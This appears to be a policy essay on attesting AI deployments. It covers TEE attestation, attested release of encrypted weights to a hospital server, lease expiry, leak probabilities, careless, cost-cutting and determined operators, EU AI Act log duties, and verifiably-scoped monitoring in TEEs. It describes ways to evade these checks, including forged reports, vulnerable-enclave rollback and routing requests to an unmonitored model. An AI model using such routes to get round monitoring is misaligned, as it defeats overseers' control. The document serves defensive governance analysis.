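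A missing attestation report matters in this setting because the customer expects one. A bank that requires attestation can refuse to deal with an AI supplier that provides none. The bank still has to trust the supplier not to fake a report using a stolen key or a chip whose security has been broken, but a supplier that did so would risk its contracts and reputation.

An app maker can do something similar for software that runs on other people's machines. If it publishes its source code with a reproducible build, customers can confirm that the app comes with the filter switched on. This proves what the company distributed, and a buyer who wants the filter has no reason to remove it.

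Hardware evidence could support an open-weight developer's claims about safety tests. Ammann and Dalrymple note in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that auditors often cannot be confident that a published result came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model afterwards. Attested audits like those that Schnabl and colleagues tested could provide that evidence. But anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat a public test, so attestation adds most when the test questions are secret or a company hosts the model.

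All this needs an independent party whose verdict others accept. Ansari therefore rates TEE attestation as impossible under pure industry self-regulation, in which companies answer only to themselves. Ansari treats this as true by definition, and allows that an industry body with accredited laboratories could serve as the independent party.

The law may give companies a reason to take part. Gomes explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers commercially supplied software, including commercial products built on open-weight models, but exempts free software supplied outside any business. A hosting company facing a claim might want an attested record that its filter was running. The owner of the desktop doesn't supply the model to anyone, so they have no use for such a record.

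## Devices managed by a provider or an employer

The owner of the home desktop can ignore the auditor because nobody expects a report from that machine or can take anything away if none arrives. When a hospital licenses a proprietary model for its own server, the contract can list the servers on which the model may run and require each one to report. The developer can then withhold the model from a server that stops reporting. Company laptops, delivery vehicles and factory robots are similar in that somebody other than the user controls their software, keys or updates.

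### Working from a list of devices

If an employer manages 300 laptops and 297 of them upload their logs on Monday, the auditor can identify the other three and ask why their logs are missing. Most laptops that miss an upload will probably be broken or away with users who are on holiday.

The person under oversight also has less control over a company laptop. The owner of a private laptop starts with full control, but an employee without administrator rights has to get past the employer's restrictions before they can change the filter. Laptops can't yet protect a whole model from their own operating system, and these restrictions partly make up for that. They don't help if the auditor suspects the employer, because the employer's IT staff have administrator rights.

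With vehicles and robots, the auditor cares more about actions than text. Microsoft recommends putting an ordinary program, which it calls a deterministic mediator, between the model and anything it can operate. The mediator allows only listed actions, limits how often the model can take them, and releases credentials such as passwords only for approved actions. Attestation can show that the mediator loaded, and a list of permitted movements is easier to review than a filter that must recognise harmful language. A permitted action can still be unsafe, so Microsoft advises adding independent approval, an interlock or a fail-safe where a mistake would be serious or irreversible. Some limits need no attestation. Gloria Z gives the example of a robot built to lift no more than 5 kg.

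The list covers only the devices on it. An employee can still go home and use an open-weight model.

### Releasing the key to the weights

A developer can ship encrypted weights to a customer and keep back the key until the customer's machine has shown what software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this procedure, known as attested key release. On the hospital's server it would work like this:

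1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts the data key with a second key. The hospital receives the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key. The second key stays in a key-management service.
2. The server starts a protected virtual machine containing the program that runs the model. The program generates a temporary key pair, and the chip signs an attestation report that includes the public half.
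3. The program sends the report and the encrypted data key to the service. The hospital's ordinary software relays these messages over an encrypted connection.
4. The service checks the report. If it passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The program recovers the data key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

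The hospital can't put its own public key into the report, because the chip's signature would no longer match. If the measured program also includes the filter and the logger, the hospital can run the developer's model only with both of them running.

The report in step 4 describes the platform and the program, but may not cover every file the program loads later. Microsoft therefore advises the verifier to also ask for evidence of provenance, meaning where the weights, tool descriptions and other components came from and how they were built. Changes the customer makes on site should then show up as departures from the approved state.

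The protection depends largely on the rules the service applies. If it accepts reports from a program in debug mode, the operator can watch the program decrypt the weights. If it still accepts an old version with a known flaw, the operator can restore that version from a backup, obtain the key, and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. Anyone who can edit the rules can also grant themselves the key.

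The developer also has to decide where the service runs. A cloud company's ready-made service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could easily change its rules. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer then has to build it securely and check the reports correctly. The third option is to run the service inside the same protected environment as the model, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security, as effectively requiring this option for the top two levels. This option has a drawback for oversight, because the developer has less to withhold if the hospital's server holds the key.

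Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the service to trace illicit decryption. This log would also help an auditor, because the developer holds it and the hospital can't edit it. If the program keeps no key after a restart, the service must release the key again every time the model restarts. The log would then show when the model started, but not what anyone asked it.

### When the released key expires

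A server that passes one check could change the next day. Microsoft treats a release as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A developer could require the hospital's server to renew its lease every day. A server that stopped reporting on Monday would then lose access to the model on Tuesday.

A daily lease would also stop a compliant server that was offline for a week. An eight-day lease would let it keep working, but the developer might have to wait eight days before a noncompliant server lost access. For disconnected systems, Microsoft suggests postponing risky operations or checking the device again when its evidence is no longer acceptable.

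The lease also depends on the program that enforces it. The program has to erase the weights from memory when the lease runs out, and it needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, which many TEEs lack. In a hospital, stopping on time could itself be harmful, since a network failure might then disable a diagnostic tool in the middle of a shift. The contract would have to say which functions continue after the lease runs out, and a dishonest operator could exploit these exceptions.

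### After a single leak

Key release works only while nobody has the decrypted weights outside the protected machines. Gloria Z notes that a model is essentially a collection of numbers, which anyone can duplicate or carry across a border. If an engineer at one hospital extracts the weights, the developer can cut off that hospital and use a new key for later shipments, but neither step affects the stolen copy. Whoever has that copy can run it without the filter or the logger, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

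The risk grows with the number of sites. If each of *n* sites independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, the probability of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 200 sites has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised comes to 87%. This assumes the sites are independent, which real sites are not, because a flaw in one type of processor exposes every customer who uses it. Still, the calculation shows why a developer might accept ten well-guarded sites and refuse 200 ordinary ones.

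The weights can leak from the developer as well as from a customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the developer may still hold unencrypted weights after training, and that an insecure backup can expose them. A thief can also steal the encrypted files and keep them until a way to decrypt them appears. Developers can reduce these risks by destroying the unencrypted copy or by running the last stages of training inside a TEE.

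If the model leaks, the hospital's server can still show that its own copy ran with the filter, but the auditor can no longer conclude that the model runs only on managed devices. If the thief keeps the copy private, others may not know that it leaked. The developer's main remaining advantage is that it can withhold newer models, which will presumably be more attractive than the stolen one.

### Three kinds of operator

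The usefulness of these measures depends on what the operator is prepared to do. Carelessness is probably common. An operator might miss firmware updates, restore an old backup, or switch off the logger to fix a fault and forget to turn it back on. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

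Published evidence suggests that the scheme would catch most of these mistakes. The attestation report shows an outdated version, and an auditor with a list to check against can easily spot a missing upload. An altered filter changes the measurement, as it did in Jin and colleagues' tests. The main exception is a mistake in something that nobody measured. Trail of Bits found gaps of this kind in WhatsApp's service, and a wrong blocking threshold could go unnoticed in the same way.

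A cost-cutting operator deliberately breaks the rules to save money but doesn't want to research a new attack. Gloria Z describes the adversary in ordinary confidential computing similarly. Such an operator might remove a filter that slows every answer, put off an update that requires downtime, or delete logs to avoid awkward questions. If the developer's service checks the measurement, an operator who removes the filter loses the key to the model, and that loss outweighs the savings.

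An easier way to evade oversight is to keep the attested server for show and send most requests to another model elsewhere. The server's reports would not reveal this, but a business has other records that an auditor can compare with the model's log. If a hospital billed for 900 scan readings in a month and the log contains 600, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 300. This comparison doesn't depend on the chip, but it isn't possible for a private laptop, because the owner has no equivalent records.

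Two workshop papers described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) could add checks at a site whose cables are known. One proposes placing a gateway device on every wire into and out of a facility to send hashes of the traffic to a verifier. The auditor can later have the operator resend selected data and check it against the hashes. The other paper shows that an auditor who knows the details of an AI system's setup can reproduce its answers exactly without identical hardware. An operator who secretly substituted a cheaper model would then struggle to explain the recorded answers. Both methods are intended for data centres, so the gateway might be excessive for a hospital with one server.

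The cost of parts would not deter this operator, since some hardware attacks need equipment that costs under $200 to build. Skill, staff time and the risk of losing the contract matter more. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to ensure that accessing protected data is not "an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, the scheme probably works against most operators trying to cut costs. It would work less well if someone sold a ready-made attack kit, much as people already trade leaked attestation keys for Android phones.

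A determined owner with laboratory skills could probably defeat the attestation. Researchers have forged reports that the verifier could not distinguish from real ones, and an operator who did the same could also receive the key to the weights. RAND's report recommends confidential computing for the models most in need of protection, but only with hardware that resists physical attack. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threat models of their server TEEs. Microsoft says physical controls have to cover what measurement can't detect. For the hospital, that would mean seals, cameras or unannounced visits.

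A company can also find it hard to keep a secret among its staff. MIRI's summary identifies whistleblower protection as an easy way to check restrictions on AI research, because it needs no new technology. Such protection could also help at a hospital where several engineers know about an interposer in the server room, since any of them could report it, but an owner who works alone has no colleagues to report them.

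### What EU law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems, which include certain uses of AI and AI in some regulated products. A general writing assistant on a company laptop would normally fall outside this category. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation.

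Article 12 requires logs of remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database, to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For most systems, it does not list what an entry must contain.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a duty for providers to keep the logs under their control, as Article 19 sets out. Deployers must keep theirs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 26(6), which activemind.legal reproduces, limits this duty to logs under the deployer's control and applies unless other laws, particularly on personal data, provide otherwise.

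These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the following dates:

| Systems | Log duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are, or are part of, a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
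| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | In any case by 2 August 2030 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved robots and other machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. Its Articles 2 and 3 require the Commission to write the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and the provider's duties under Article 19 into the machinery rules, and those changes should apply by 2 August 2028. They do not list Article 26, the deployer's duty. An assistant built into a robot is not automatically a safety component, because the regulation's recitals exclude functions meant solely for convenience or helping the user.

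Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, hash chains, protected hardware or attestation. A hospital could satisfy its wording with an ordinary text file that an administrator can edit. When the model runs on the customer's server, the customer will often control the logs, so the duty to keep them for six months can leave the evidence with the party it might incriminate.

The law relies partly on penalties instead. Under the July regulation, operators that the EU's AI Office supervises directly can be fined for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The threat of a fine discourages operators from editing a log before handing it over, but the AI Office still needs a way to detect edits. Forward-secure logs could provide one, though Article 12 does not require them.

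A newer rule, added by the July regulation, deals with filters more directly. From 2 December 2026, it bans the marketing of systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals give runtime guardrails and content filters as examples. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't involve significant technical modification. An attested filter might help a provider show that its safeguard was in place, but the provider would need testing to show that the safeguard works, which is the recitals' standard.

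*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. A log that also recorded roles, delegation and oversight would help an investigator understand why a doctor accepted a wrong answer, but it would also contain more information about the doctor.

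### What a log of conversations exposes

People tell AI assistants about their health, money, families and employers, and a week of requests can reveal things the user never stated. On a company laptop, a manager could use the log to read an employee's draft complaint about that manager. Anyone who deploys a high-risk system at work must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but telling employees about a log does not make its contents less private.

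The auditor may not need to read the conversations. Gloria Z suggests moving the controls into the attested software, which would send every request through the filter and record only metadata, such as the computing resources used. A second private AI system would review flagged conversations. But metadata can still identify people, since an observer may be able to match the timing and volume of requests to a known user. Publishing a plain hash of each request can also reveal short messages, because anyone can hash a list of likely ones and look for a match.

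A commenter on Gloria Z's post objects that privacy-preserving monitoring could easily become ordinary monitoring, and that governments will make that change. A reply points out that users of the big AI services already share such details with a company that has little to restrain it except the fear of whistleblowers. That is a fair point about hosted services, but the objection is harder to dismiss for a local machine, where conversations would otherwise stay with the user and any monitoring is a loss of privacy.

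### Monitoring within a signed scope

*Verifiably-scoped monitoring* is an attempt to limit what the monitor can look for. Ben Penchas and two co-authors proposed it in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They address the problem that a system which searches conversations for bioweapons could just as easily search them for political opinions if someone changed its instructions, which the people it monitors can't see.

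In the protocol, the AI company and its customer sign a Plan that specifies the permitted questions and the form of the answers. An openly available language model then applies the Plan inside an attested TEE. The software rejects any question outside the Plan, and neither side can change the Plan without the other's signature.

*Auditor in a box*, a post by one of the co-authors, explains how this could replace a zero-retention agreement. The TEE generates a key pair and publishes the public key. The AI company encrypts each conversation with that key and stores only the encrypted version, which it can't read. The company later submits a question. The TEE decrypts the conversations, checks the question against the Plan, runs it, and releases the agreed output. If that output is a single yes or no, each run reveals at most one bit, even if the language model misbehaves, so a weekly question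 would reveal at most 52 bits a year.

In the post's example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and the company may ask only what percentage are about work. The software removes personal details, applies a minimum group size of three to the results, and releases only the totals. The prototype runs on a commercial confidential-computing service and can carry out such plans from start to finish.

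The post reports no measurements of accuracy or speed, and the demonstration is not secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase the plans. Nobody has tested it against an opponent trying to break it. Even a finished version would depend on the TEE being intact and the language model classifying correctly. Because the model is public, a dishonest party could practise on a copy until it found text that the model misclassified. To counter this, the post suggests choosing at random among several models or letting each side add a secret filter.

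Wrongly flagged users can appeal. They may correct an error in the data or propose another question whose answer would clear them, and the TEE evaluates either under signed instructions. A public record of rejected appeals would expose anyone who kept trying variations. The post claims that this can settle almost any dispute, which seems too optimistic, since a nurse who asked about lethal doses to prevent an overdose may have no document to show that this was the reason.

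*Agentic Witnessing* proposes a similar arrangement for private data such as a company's source code. An attested AI auditor inspects the data, and the outside party may ask the auditor only a limited number of true-or-false questions.

Both designs protect the privacy of the data better than they show that the data is complete. A reader of *Auditor in a box* objects that a party who submits its own data can easily tamper with it, and suggests connecting the TEE directly to the data centre. In the hosted version of verifiably-scoped monitoring, the AI company encrypts the conversations as they happen, so the customer has no chance to remove any. If the model ran on the hospital's server, the hospital would store the encrypted log and could leave entries out before they reached the TEE, unless the attested program also included the logger and its counter.

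The post similarly distinguishes proving that a check ran from proving that nothing else happened. It proposes periodic visits for the second, in which a human auditor with access to the whole system confirms that the checks are still connected to the systems in use. A hospital or an employer could agree to such visits in a contract.

The signatures also protect only the parties who sign. If an employer and an AI company agree to search employees' conversations for signs of union organising, the TEE will show that they kept to that scope, even though the employees have not signed anything.
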